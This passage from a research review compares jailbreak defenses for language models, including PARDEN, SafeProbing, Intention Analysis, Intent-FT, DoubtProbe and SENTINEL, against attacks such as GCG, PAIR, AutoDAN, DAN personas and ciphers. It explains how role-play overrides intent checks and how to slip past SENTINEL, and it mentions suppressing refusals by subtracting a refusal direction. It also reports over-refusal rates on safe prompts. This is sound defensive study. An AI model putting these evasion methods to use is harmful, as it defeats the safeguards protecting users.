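Self-examination assumes that a model that can be tricked into writing something harmful can still label it correctly. Wang and colleagues doubted this when they proposed backtranslation, arguing that safety training teaches models to refuse rather than to classify. Zhang and colleagues, who developed PARDEN, made the same argument and observed that models asked for a label often reply that they need more context.

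Wang and colleagues tested the idea with a baseline they called response check. The target model reads its own answer, without the prompt, and rates from 1 to 10 how badly the answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. They blocked answers rated 5 or higher for GPT-3.5, but only those rated 10 for Llama-2 and Vicuna. The table shows the defense success rates, with the undefended model's rate in parentheses.

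| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama-2-13B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% (94%) | 100% (66%) | 30% (8%) |
| PAIR, against the bare model | 66% (36%) | 82% (64%) | 32% (8%) |
| PAIR, adaptive | 46% (36%) | 68% (64%) | 6% (8%) |
| AutoDAN | 96% (64%) | 100% (40%) | 12% (4%) |

According to the caption of the original table, Wang and colleagues include response check only for GPT-3.5 because the method doesn't work reasonably on the other models, but the table has figures for all three models. Vicuna's results fit that explanation, but on Llama-2 response check stopped every GCG and AutoDAN attack and 82% of the replayed PAIR attacks. It didn't ruin Llama-2's ordinary answers either, since the model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench with response check (7.30) than with backtranslation (7.26).

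Wang and colleagues report that Llama-2 and Vicuna rated most harmless cases as unethical or illegal, so they set the threshold at 10 to avoid blocking these. This probably explains part of Vicuna's poor result, since a harmful answer that it rated 9 still reached the user. The 30% and 32% figures come from one question with one cutoff. Brown and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with a smaller Vicuna. When they simply asked it whether each answer was harmful, it caught almost all the harmful answers that GCG produced.

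Brown and colleagues concluded that GCG's strings break a model's refusals but leave its ability to classify intact. Their prompt-only test is weak evidence for this because Vicuna flagged every harmless request that carried an optimized string, as well as the harmful ones, so it may have been reacting to the string. The answer-only test is stronger evidence because the checker normally never received the string, yet still classified the same model's harmful answers as harmful.

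Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, found that a model chose refusal slightly more often when they asked it to decide whether to comply than when they let it respond normally. This later result also seems to favor classification, but the model classified the user's request rather than a draft answer. Their main analysis used LLaVA-1.5-13B, which reads images as well as text, on requests whose harmful words appeared only in the image. The higher refusal rate could also mean that the model was more cautious about everything, rather than better at spotting harm.

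Across the defenses they tried, Long and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between success rates in classification and in normal responses. A defense that helps with one will often help with the other, but not reliably enough for a developer to test only one.

Zhao and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running self-examination and backtranslation against the same seven jailbreaks. Backtranslation did better on the strongly safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, and self-examination did better on the weakly trained Mistral-7B. This makes sense if a model can classify a text as harmful without having learned to refuse the request behind it. Wang and colleagues seem to be right about some models, but the wording of the question and the cutoff affect results enough that a bad result with one prompt doesn't show that a model can't classify harmful text.

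### PARDEN: asking the model to repeat itself

PARDEN also has the target model look afresh at its finished answer, but asks it to repeat the answer rather than label it. The prompt contains the answer and a few examples of texts with their copies. A safety-trained model should copy a harmless answer but refuse to repeat a harmful one, since that would mean writing something harmful again.

The defense then has to tell a copy from a refusal. Instead of searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", it measures how much the new text overlaps with the draft. The measure is BLEU, which researchers developed for comparing machine translations with human ones:

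*BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)*

*pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the copy that also occur in the draft, *wₙ* is the weight given to sequences of length *n*, and *BP* is a penalty for copies that are too short. An exact copy scores 1.

For example, suppose the score counts only single words and adjacent pairs, with equal weights. If the draft is "turn the dial to the left" and the model writes "turn the dial to the right", five of the six words and four of the five pairs match, so the score is √(5/6 × 4/5), or about 0.82. A refusal such as "I cannot repeat the text above" shares one word with the draft and no pairs, so it scores 0. PARDEN blocks any draft whose score falls below a chosen threshold.

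Real refusals score higher than this because the model often mentions what it is refusing. On the test data, harmless drafts averaged 0.946 and harmful ones 0.435. One of the harmful drafts was a fake news report about a cyberattack on the world's banks. The model discussed the attack at some length in its refusal, which scored 0.49, still well below a normal copy. When asked directly, the same model had called the report harmless, perhaps because nothing in it looks wrong if you don't know it's fake.

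To compare PARDEN with direct questioning, Zhang and colleagues collected 552 harmless instructions and several hundred harmful answers. GCG produced only 60 successful jailbreaks from 520 requests, so they obtained most of the harmful answers by writing the start of the model's reply for it. They then set both methods to catch 90% of the harmful answers. On Llama-2-7B, direct questioning flagged 24.8% of the harmless answers and PARDEN flagged 2.0%. The 24.8% is much worse than the 9% that Phute and colleagues reported for Llama 2 on its own answers, although their version caught more of the harmful ones. The larger test is probably the better guide to how direct questioning performs. Neither test focused on harmful answers that keep a story's plot and dialogue.

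The model reads the whole draft but only needs to repeat the first few dozen tokens, by which point it has usually either refused or started copying. Zhang and colleagues got their best results with 60 tokens. Longer copies were slightly less reliable, because small errors accumulate and make a faithful copy look like a refusal.

Like backtranslation, PARDEN relies on the model to refuse harmful content, but the weakness is more severe in PARDEN. Mistral-7B repeated almost anything it was given. To catch 90% of the harmful answers with Mistral as the checker, PARDEN would have had to flag every harmless answer in four of the five comparisons. Backtranslation helped a later version of Mistral in tests by Zhao and colleagues. One likely reason is that a model is more likely to refuse a blunt request for something illegal than an instruction to copy a paragraph.

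PARDEN also misses text that is harmful only because of its purpose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of fake product reviews, which look exactly like real ones. They question whether this should count as a failure, since a user could get the same text by lying about what it was for.

They also noticed that models copy gibberish badly. This might help catch encoded answers, which backtranslation tends to let through, but it could also cause false alarms when a user asks for nonsense verse.

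### Judging several answers

Checking a single draft can miss a harmful request, because a jailbreak that works half the time will sometimes produce a harmless answer, and a checker will sometimes misclassify a harmful one. Generating several answers to the same prompt and checking each gives the defense more chances to detect the request, but the effect depends heavily on how the defense combines the verdicts.

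Suppose a checker catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and its errors on five answers are independent. If one flag is enough to block a request, the defense catches 99.97% of requests that produce five harmful answers, but it also blocks 23% of legitimate requests. If blocking takes three flags, it catches 94% of the harmful requests and blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the answers come from the same model and the same prompt. If a story makes one harmful answer look innocent, it will probably do the same for the other four.

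The voting defense that Jaiswal and colleagues describe generates three to five answers, checks each one, and chooses an answer that matches the majority verdict, or refuses if there is a tie. In their tests, it was less effective than a single check by DeepSeek-R1.

Huang and Nonato de Paula (2025), in *Defend LLMs Through Self-Consciousness*, used the stricter rule and put everything in one prompt. Their instructions tell the model to write five answers to the user's question, score each for harm from 0 to 10, and apologize instead of answering if any score is above 0. The user's prompt comes after these instructions. This saves a separate call to a checker, but the model no longer judges the answers afresh, because it writes and scores them in the same reply, with the attacker's text still in view. An attacker who can assign the model a character could presumably also tell that character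 to score every answer 0.

Huang and Nonato de Paula tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters on two sets of harmful prompts, comparing a version that writes and scores five answers with one that writes and scores only one. The five-answer version usually did better. On a set of 720 prompts that mixed several attack techniques, it raised Vicuna's defense success rate from 77% to 97%. But the rate fell in three of the 14 comparisons, most sharply for Zephyr, which dropped from 80% to 66% on the same prompts. Huang and Nonato de Paula suggest that the longer task was too complex for some of the models, which is plausible for a small model that has to write five answers, score them and apply a rule in one go.

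A rule that refuses at a score of 1 out of 10 could easily block legitimate requests, but neither set contained any.

### SafeProbing: checking during the writing

All the methods described so far check a finished answer, but SafeProbing, by Zhao and colleagues, checks while the model is still writing. It looks for the beginnings of the warning that models sometimes add to harmful answers.

At a random 20% of the steps in the answer, the defense takes the text so far and appends the words "Note that this is". It doesn't let the model continue from there. It only measures how likely the model would be to write "illegal and unethical" next:

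*L = −(1/k) · Σ log P(dᵢ | prompt, answer so far, "Note that this is", d₁ … dᵢ₋₁)*, summed from *i* = 1 to *k*

The *dᵢ* are the *k* tokens of "illegal and unethical". A low *L* means the phrase is a natural continuation. If *L* drops below 2.0 (again about 13.5% per token), the defense stops the answer and sends a fixed refusal. Otherwise it discards the added words and continues the answer.

One of their examples is a guide to identity theft, which the attacker had requested as a way to help prevent it. After the introduction, *L* was 4.37, a typical probability of about 1%. After a passage on collecting victims' personal details, it was 0.16, or about 85%. After the last paragraph, which recommends better security, it was 5.29, or about 0.5%. A probe at the end would have let the whole guide through. The same could happen with a story that explains a crime in its middle chapters and ends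 with an arrest.

Timing matters more for some models than for others. Against AutoDAN-Turbo, a later relative of AutoDAN, a single probe at the end raised Qwen's defense success rate only from 26.7% to 28.8%, while repeated probes raised it to 96.0%. On Mistral, the single probe alone reached 86.9%.

The probes in the main tests came from a lightly fine-tuned copy of the target model. Zhao and colleagues trained it mainly on 600 labeled answers, so that it would assign the warning a higher probability after harmful text and a lower one after harmless text. The original model still writes everything the user reads. The method also works without the extra training, though it separates harmful answers from harmless ones less cleanly.

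Unlike the checker in *LLM Self Defense*, the probe runs with the user's prompt, including the story, in context alongside the answer. The story interferes less than one would expect, perhaps because the probe doesn't ask the model for a judgment that the story could change.

The wording of the warning matters a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues measured *L* on harmful answers from the original Qwen, "illegal and unethical" averaged 0.58, "against the law" averaged 2.28, and "not allowed and harmful" averaged 4.39. With the threshold at 2.0, the last phrase would have missed more than nine in ten of those answers, although it describes them just as well. The probe measures whether a particular phrase would fit at that point in the text. "Illegal and unethical" might also fit after a murder in a detective novel, since the murder is both.

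## Finding the intent in the prompt, or in the prompt and answer together

In their original forms, backtranslation and self-examination ignore the prompt because the attacker wrote it. But the prompt also contains the request, and a defense that can find the request there doesn't need to wait for a draft answer. Intention Analysis, Intent-FT and DoubtProbe look for the user's purpose in the prompt alone. SENTINEL compares the prompt with the answer while the model is still writing it.

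### Intention Analysis: stating the purpose first

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, had the target model state what the user wants before answering. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed PARDEN.) The defense sends the model two messages:

1. The first contains the user's prompt, preceded by an instruction to identify its "essential intention" with a focus on safety, ethics and legality. The model must not answer the prompt yet, and its reply has to begin with "The essential intention of the query is".
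2. The second tells the model to answer the prompt with that intention in mind, while keeping to its own safety rules. The user gets this reply.

Backtranslation also produces a plain statement of the request, but tests it without the story. In Intention Analysis, the story is still in the conversation when the model writes its final answer. Having the user's own words makes the purpose easier for the model to find, but the story can still mislead the model when it answers, even after it has identified the purpose.

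The table shows attack success rates without and with the defense. The DAN column covers 1,560 prompts built from jailbreaks that people shared online.

| Target model | DAN-style prompts | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 48.4% → 3.4% | 90.0% → 0% | 100% → 10.5% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 29.0% → 5.5% | 100% → 0% | 99.5% → 2.0% |
| MPT-30B | 55.4% → 5.4% | 100% → 4.8% | not tested |
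| DeepSeek-67B | 53.1% → 3.8% | 94.4% → 7.6% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.3% → 0.6% | 2.8% → 0% | not tested |

The scoring may overstate how well the defense works against DeepInception and AutoDAN. For those attacks, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained any of 27 phrases, including "illegal" and "unethical". The defense has the model consider ethics and legality, so the model may use these words more often even when it complies. For the DAN prompts, GPT-3.5 judged the answers instead, and the attack success rates still fell sharply.

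It is less clear that the stated intention explains the protection. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a placeholder or random tokens, the attack success rate on DAN prompts stayed below 10%. Correct statements worked better, but much of the protection must come from something else, perhaps the extra turn or the reminder about safety rules. Backtranslation depends much more on guessing the intent well.

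Naming the intention also doesn't guarantee a refusal. On SAP200, a set of prompts that hide requests in code and split text, MPT-30B produced the required statement almost every time but still gave harmful final answers to about 19% of the prompts, compared with 0.3% for Vicuna-7B. Zhang and colleagues counted an intention as recognized whenever the reply began with the required words, so some of MPT-30B's statements may have misidentified the intention.

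They also compared Intention Analysis with self-examination, but not with backtranslation. On DAN prompts, attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time when Vicuna-7B checked its own answers and 3.4% of the time with Intention Analysis. This large gap favors reading the prompt, but Vicuna's ability to judge its own answers varied widely in the tests by Wang and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues.

Unlike backtranslation, Intention Analysis can alter the answers it lets through. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary requests, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With Intention Analysis, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the tested model's answer fell from 78.8% to 69.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 86.4% to 78.6% for DeepSeek-67B, but rose slightly for Vicuna-13B.

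### How role-play overrides the analysis

The weakness of Intention Analysis is that its instruction and the attacker's text arrive in the same user message, so the model has no formal reason to prioritize either. An attacker who tells the model to disregard earlier directives and play a character with no restrictions can cancel the instruction to analyze the attacker's text.

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced SENTINEL, gives two examples with the "Developer Mode" persona. The first used a version of Intention Analysis that takes less compute, in which a single message asks for both the analysis and the answer. The model skipped the analysis and gave harmful instructions. In the second example, which used the two-message version, the model began its first reply with the required phrase and described the request correctly, but then slipped into character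 and wrote the harmful text. It refused only in its second reply.

The two-message failure is less serious because a service that hides the first reply would have shown the user only that refusal. The failure does show that a model can identify a harmful purpose and help with it in the same reply.

Chen and colleagues also measured attack success rates on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Each cell gives the Llama rate followed by the Qwen rate. GPT-Fuzz produces new jailbreaks by mutating existing templates, many of which use role-play.

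| Attack | Intention Analysis, one message | Intention Analysis, two messages | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.7% / 7.3% | 1.0% / 2.7% | 2.3% / 3.0% |
| PAIR | 19.7% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 9.7% | 3.7% / 5.0% |
| AutoDAN | 18.3% / 21.7% | 9.3% / 12.0% | 0.3% / 0.3% |
| GPT-Fuzz | 15.3% / 24.3% | 8.7% / 13.0% | 0.7% / 0.7% |

The results fit this explanation. Intention Analysis did well against GCG, whose gibberish gives the model no competing role to play, and worse against AutoDAN and GPT-Fuzz, which do give it one. The two-message version did better throughout, probably in part because its last instruction comes after the attacker's text.

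Disguises can also make a harmless request look suspicious. In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Intention Analysis on Qwen-Plus while evaluating their own defense. With Intention Analysis, jailbreaks succeeded 12.6% of the time in their original form and 25.4% after rewriting with methods that included nested stories, ciphers and translation. The model also refused 34.9% of a set of safe prompts, which included prompts that only sounded dangerous and ordinary requests in jailbreak-style disguises.

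Xiang and colleagues think the disguises led the model to infer harmful intent where there was none. The comparison didn't include an undefended model, so the defense may not have caused some of these refusals. Still, a checker that reads only the answer wouldn't detect a persona or cipher that left no trace in it. A story, though, usually shapes the answer too.

### Intent-FT: training the habit

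Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the intent of every request, rather than just instructing them to. They started with 100 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with the plain request behind it. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V3, received both versions and wrote an explanation that derived the plain request from the disguised one, followed by a safe answer. The model in training received only the disguised prompt and learned to produce the explanation and the answer.

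They mixed in five harmless examples for every harmful one, and included statements of intent in these too. The statements never label a request as safe or harmful, because a wrong label could lead directly to a wrong refusal. In use, the system ends each prompt with a marker that signals the model to state the intent first.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on 100 harmful requests. One of the attacks combined a hand-written template with an automated search. GPT-4.1 scored the answers for harm, and an attack counted as a success only if the answer scored 10 out of 10. Wang and colleagues used the same generous rule. The table gives attack success rates.

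| Target model | Attack | No defense | Intention Analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| | Template and search | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| | DeepInception | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| | Template and search | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| | DeepInception | 63% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| | Template and search | 63% | 48% | 0% |
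| | DeepInception | 86% | 0% | 0% |

Asking for the intent was enough to stop DeepInception's fixed nested-story template on all three models. The training helped most against attacks that search for wording that works. Even so, PAIR succeeded on 40 of the 100 requests against GPT-4.1-mini.

Learning to state an intent doesn't protect a model by itself. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the harmless examples, it learned the format but remained easy to jailbreak. Adding about 60 disguised harmful examples gave it a robust defense.

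Another test suggests that the content of the statement matters too. It used PAIR prompts that had fooled the undefended models and added the intentions that Intent-FT models had inferred from them. GPT-4.1-mini then resisted nearly all the attacks and Llama resisted many more, though Qwen improved little. The placeholder results for Intention Analysis, which seem to conflict with this, came from DAN prompts. An extra turn and a safety reminder may be enough to defeat a stock persona, but when a prompt is tailored to one request, the model may need to work out what that request is.

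Training also reduced needless refusals. On 250 safe questions from XSTest, Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refused less often with Intent-FT than with no defense. In a question about how to "smash" an exam, for example, a model trained with Intent-FT correctly interpreted "smash" as doing well. Intention Analysis made the models more likely to refuse such questions, which Yeo and colleagues attribute to its repeated safety reminders.

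### DoubtProbe: summarizing the request and rebuilding it

DoubtProbe tries to turn the difficulty of reading a disguised prompt into a warning sign. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DoubtProbe*, reasoned that a summary of a deceptive prompt will often lose the part the attacker hid. The method has four steps:

1. A model turns the prompt into a structured summary of the task, the goal, the main blocks of content and any procedure for decoding or assembling them. Its instructions tell it not to judge whether the request is harmful.
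2. Another call rebuilds the request from the summary, without seeing the original.
3. A comparison of the original, the summary and the rebuilt request looks for important details that have disappeared or become vague. If it finds a serious mismatch, the defense blocks the request.
4. A separate audit looks for harmful intent in the original prompt. The defense also blocks the request if the audit finds any.

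The target model can write its answer in the meantime, but the user doesn't see it until both checks have finished.

The rebuilding step can't restore a detail that the summary left out. Let *f(Q)* be the summary of a request *Q*, and let *φ(Q)* be a detail that matters for harm, such as the name of a chemical. If *f(Q₁) = f(Q₂)* but *φ(Q₁) ≠ φ(Q₂)*, the rebuilding model receives the same input in both cases and can't reliably recover both details. The loss should then show up in the comparison. This is nearly the opposite of backtranslation, which needs its reconstruction to succeed. However, a summary of a long, intricate scene could also lose details even if the scene hides nothing.

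Yin and colleagues tested each half of the defense separately with Qwen2.5-72B. CodeAttack hides requests in code-like structures such as lists and stacks. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | No defense | Rebuild and compare only | Audit only | Full DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 15.2% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| PAIR, existing prompts | 45.1% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
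| DAN | 42.8% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 24.9% |

Rebuilding the request works very well against CodeAttack but does almost nothing against DAN. A role-play prompt is usually coherent text that states its request openly, so a summary can preserve both the character and the request, leaving no mismatch to detect in the comparison.

In the DAN row, the undefended model gave harmful answers to about 167 of the 390 prompts. The comparison alone stopped 2 of these and the audit alone stopped 40, so together they should have stopped at most 42, but the full system stopped 70. A likely reason is that the full system's audit also receives the rebuilt request, which may state the purpose with less of the persona around it. If so, restating the request helped against role-play by giving the audit a plainer text to judge.

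The full system refused 2.2% of ordinary requests and 1.6% of safe requests that sounded suspicious. Attacks that could adapt to the system succeeded more often than fixed prompts. On 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time and a version of AutoDAN succeeded 22%.

### SENTINEL: matching the prompt with the answer

SENTINEL is based on the idea that a useful answer has to be about what the attacker wants, however long the disguise is. Chen and colleagues look for the parts of the prompt and the answer that most resemble each other. These should contain the real request, while the parts of the prompt with no counterpart in the answer are probably disguise.

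#### Finding the matching passages

SENTINEL cuts the prompt and the unfinished answer into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, moving forward one token at a time. For each window, it averages the target model's final-layer activations, the internal numbers from which the model predicts the next token. It then scales the average to length 1 to get a vector *fᵢ* that roughly represents the meaning of window *i*. The distance between two windows is *‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖²*, which is small if they mean similar things.

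It then gives every window a weight. The prompt weights *p* must be at least zero and add up to 1, and so must the answer weights *q*. SENTINEL looks for the weights that minimize

*pᵀCq − α(pᵀAp + qᵀBq)*

The table *C* holds the distances between prompt windows and answer windows, *A* those between pairs of prompt windows, and *B* those between pairs of answer windows. The superscript *T* turns a column of weights into a row, so *pᵀCq* is the average distance between a prompt window and an answer window picked at random according to their weights. This average is small when the weight falls on passages that match.

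The diversity term, in parentheses, measures how much the chosen windows differ from others in the same text. Without it, the lowest score would come from putting all the weight on the single closest pair of windows, which might contain only a fragment of the request. The number *α* sets how much diversity counts, and Chen and colleagues use 0.25.

For example, suppose a pirate scene involves tying a bowline around a post, and the prompt and answer each have one window about the knot and one about the post. Matching windows are 0.2 apart, and all other pairs are 0.8 apart. Putting all the weight on the knot gives a score of 0.2. Splitting it equally between the knot and the post gives an average distance of 0.5 and a diversity of 0.4 in each text, so the score is 0.5 − 0.8*α*. This score is 0.5 with no diversity term, 0.3 when *α* is 0.25, and 0.1 when *α* is 0.5.

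So at 0.25 the term weakens the pull toward one pair but doesn't remove it. The same holds in general, because the objective equals

*(1 − 2α)(Vₚ + V_q) + ‖mₚ − m_q‖²*

where *mₚ* and *m_q* are the weighted averages of the prompt and answer vectors, and *Vₚ* and *V_q* are their variances around those averages. Below *α* = 0.5, spreading the weight still carries a cost. Chen and colleagues nevertheless got their best results at 0.25, and higher values brought in more irrelevant text. SENTINEL begins with equal weights and takes only five optimization steps, so it probably stops before the weight can collapse onto one pair.

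#### From passages to a verdict

Each token *t* then gets an importance score:

*sₜ = (1/|Wₜ|) · Σ a_w*, summed over the windows *w* in *Wₜ*

*Wₜ* is the set of windows that contain the token, *|Wₜ|* is their number, and *a_w* is a window's weight after rescaling to between 0 and 1. SENTINEL applies five evenly spaced cutoffs to these scores. For each cutoff *θᵢ*, it extracts a passage made up of the prompt and answer tokens that score at least *θᵢ*. A low cutoff keeps much of the disguise, while a high one may remove part of the request. SENTINEL keeps the passage with the highest total importance and the one that resembles it least.

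To judge how harmful a passage is, SENTINEL uses a refusal direction. Before deployment, the developer runs harmful and harmless requests through the target model and averages its activations for each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the refusal direction *r̂*. (As Yeo and colleagues describe, anyone with access to a model's weights can also subtract this direction to suppress refusals.) SENTINEL feeds each passage *z* to the model, reads the activation *h(z)* at the same layer and token position, and computes the projection

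*score(z) = h(z) · r̂*

For example, if *h(z)* were (3, 1) and *r̂* were (0.6, 0.8), the score would be 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. A high score means the passage produces activations typical of a harmful request.

SENTINEL averages the scores of the two passages and stops the answer if the average exceeds a threshold, *τ*. Chen and colleagues set *τ* two standard deviations above the average score for harmless prompts, so about 97.5% of harmless prompts should fall below it if their scores follow a normal distribution. If those scores averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, *τ* would be 2.0. Passages scoring 2.6 and 1.8 would average 2.2, and the model would refuse.

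SENTINEL checks the answer every 10 tokens, up to 10 times, so it covers only the first 100 tokens. Most jailbreak answers state their subject almost immediately, which lets SENTINEL stop them early. But a story can spend its first 100 tokens setting the scene and reach the harmful content after the checks have ended. SafeProbing samples points throughout the answer.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues used 300 harmful test cases for each attack. They also measured refusals of ordinary safe prompts and of borderline prompts from OR-Bench, which are safe but sound harmful. Each cell shows the rate without SENTINEL, then with it.

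| Target model | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | GPT-Fuzz success | Ordinary prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.00% → 2.00% | 90.33% → 0.67% | 90.33% → 2.67% | 0.53% → 1.59% | 1.73% → 24.66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.33% → 7.33% | 84.67% → 2.67% | 39.67% → 4.33% | 0.53% → 2.05% | 5.34% → 20.76% |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.00% → 2.33% | 4.00% → 0% | 32.67% → 1.00% | 0.93% → 3.05% | 15.76% → 34.02% |
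| Llama-3-8B | 18.33% → 1.66% | 3.67% → 0.67% | 16.33% → 1.67% | 0.77% → 3.09% | 7.44% → 29.70% |

The protection is strong, and ordinary users would rarely notice it. On borderline prompts, though, Mistral's refusal rate rose from about one in 58 to about one in four. Circuit Breaker, which retrains the model to disrupt its own harmful outputs, did worse on the same model, refusing 67.88% of OR-Bench prompts and letting through 16.33% of PAIR attacks. DoubtProbe's 1.6% is not comparable because Yin and colleagues used a different set of OR-Bench prompts, none of which their undefended model refused.

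Role-play makes the matching less precise. Chen and colleagues measured how often a word from the original request scored higher than a word from the disguise, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was close to 1 for GCG and AutoDAN, but about 0.9 for GPT-Fuzz on Llama-2 and 0.75 on Vicuna. GPT-Fuzz assigns roles such as an evil doctor, and Vicuna tended to act out the role instead of answering the request. SENTINEL still stopped most of these attacks because the roles looked harmful, but for the same reason it might also block legitimate fiction with a villain who is meant to look harmful.

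The matching can also pick up text that the attacker planted. In one AutoDAN example, the hidden request was for a script that damages a hard drive, and the prompt told the model to begin with "Sure, here is how to". The model complied. The "how" in that dictated opening got the highest score in the prompt, 1.00, while no word of the request scored above 0.71. An attacker might exploit this by having the model open with several harmless sentences copied from the prompt. The closest test of this used RADICAL, an attack that mixes harmless requests with the harmful one. SENTINEL reduced RADICAL's success rate on Mistral from 68.33% to 3.00%.

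#### Hiding the intent from the matching

Chen and colleagues also attacked SENTINEL on Vicuna-7B with full access to the model. The attacker added 20 adjustable vectors to the prompt, which gives more freedom than choosing real words, and optimized them to minimize

*L = L_beh + L_adv*

*L_beh* is low when the model is likely to begin with a compliant phrase. *L_adv* is the average of *σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)* over all pairs of a request token *i* and another token *j*, where *s* is the importance score and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *L_adv* is low when the request tokens score below the other tokens, which would make SENTINEL extract the wrong passages.

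When *L_beh* required only a compliant opening, the attack did hide the request. The matching measure fell to between 0.14 and 0.32, well below chance. But the answers often went off topic or turned into gibberish, and only 3.00% to 6.67% of attacks succeeded. When the attacker also required the opening to name the harmful task, the answers stayed on topic, but the measure rose to about 0.95, and 4.33% to 5.33% of attacks succeeded.

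This is good evidence that an attacker can't easily hide the purpose of an answer while keeping the answer useful, which is the central argument for reading answers. It comes from a single model, though, and some of the attacks may have been weak. GCG prompts written without SENTINEL in mind succeeded 6.00% of the time against the same defended model, more often than either adaptive version of GCG.

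It is also hard to tell how much of SENTINEL's success comes from the answer, since it reads the prompt too. In tests, matching worked better than random importance scores or scoring the whole text, but no test used a version that reads only the answer. The clearest sign that the answer contributes comes from DSA, an attack that breaks the request into a puzzle for the model to reassemble, so that the request appears in fluent form only in the answer. On Llama-2, DSA succeeded 12.33% of the time with no defense, 9.67% with IBProtector, which filters only the prompt, and 2.00% with SENTINEL. On Vicuna, the two defenses differed by less than two percentage points.

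The white-box attacker targeted only the matching. An attacker could also try to lower the projection on the refusal direction, or simply ask for a scene that takes more than 100 tokens to reach the instructions. In that case, the answer's purpose would become clear only after SENTINEL's last check.

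## Later tests on role-play and nested-story attacks

Most results so far come from people testing defenses they had invented. They chose the attacks, target models and settings, and any of these choices can favor a method. Two papers from 2026 reran the older defenses under other conditions. Mia and colleagues ran self-examination, PARDEN, Intention Analysis and SafeProbing against nine attacks. Zhao and colleagues reran backtranslation and self-examination against seven attacks while testing SafeProbing. Zhao's group had a reason to want SafeProbing to perform best, but no obvious reason to favor either older method over the other.

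### Nine attacks on Llama 3.1

Mia and colleagues put each defense inside a small agent, a system in which models can plan, use tools and store notes. Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the final answer. The attacks disguised the first 50 harmful requests in AdvBench. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer gave meaningful help, with manual checks of its verdicts.

They call their self-examination defense Self-Eval. Zhao and colleagues use the same name for the method from *LLM Self Defense*, which they ran with code from AISafetyLab, an open-source toolkit. The two defenses may still use different prompts, and the wording and placement of the question can change the results a lot. It is safest to treat each result as applying only to the version of self-examination tested.

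The table gives attack success rates. Jailbroken is a mixed set of disguises, including role-play, from the paper of that name. CodeChameleon encrypts the request and presents it as a programming task, and Cipher has the user and the model communicate in cipher.

| Attack | No defense | Self-Eval | PARDEN | Intention Analysis | SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
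| DeepInception | 42% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| PAIR | 22% | 10% | 16% | 4% | 8% |
| TAP | 40% | 38% | 16% | 16% | 18% |
| Jailbroken | 22% | 20% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| CodeChameleon | 62% | 22% | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Cipher | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all nine | 34.00% | 17.78% | 5.33% | 4.22% | 5.11% |

The two attacks missing from the table, GCG and one that shows the model examples of harmful answers, almost never worked even without a defense.

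Self-Eval roughly halved the average attack success rate, far from the "virtually 0" that Phute and colleagues had claimed. DeepInception's nested stories still worked on 13 of the 50 requests, down from 21. TAP's successes went from 20 to 19, which is no evidence of an effect. Differences of two or three requests are probably chance here. For example, PAIR's success rate was 28% with Erase-and-Check and 22% without it, even though this defense, which deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains, should only be able to block attacks.

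Self-Eval's perfect score against Cipher is also weaker evidence for the defense than it seems, because the attack is probably fragile. Fourteen of the 16 defenses reduced its success rate to 0%, including several that have little in common with Self-Eval.

Like Self-Eval, PARDEN checks a finished draft, and it stopped every AutoDAN and DeepInception attack. This supports its developers' argument that models are better at refusing harmful text than at labeling it. However, PARDEN blocks any draft that the model copies badly, and a strange nested story may be hard to copy whether or not it is harmful. PARDEN stopped only 3 of 11 successful PAIR attacks. PAIR's prompts are ordinary prose, so the answers may have been easier to copy.

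PARDEN's good results also didn't carry over to another model. Mia and colleagues tested plainly worded unsafe prompts from XSTest, with Qwen3.5-4B writing the final answers. The share of harmful answers was 3.67% without a defense and 44.33% with PARDEN. A filter that only releases or blocks drafts shouldn't be able to add harmful answers, so something in the implementation probably worked badly with this model.

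Two simpler defenses beat Self-Eval on Llama. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, lowered the average attack success rate to 6.44%. Paraphrasing lowered it to 0.67%, although it did poorly in the earlier tests. But paraphrasing also raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 2.51% to 6.50% on the plain unsafe prompts from XSTest, which have no disguise to remove.

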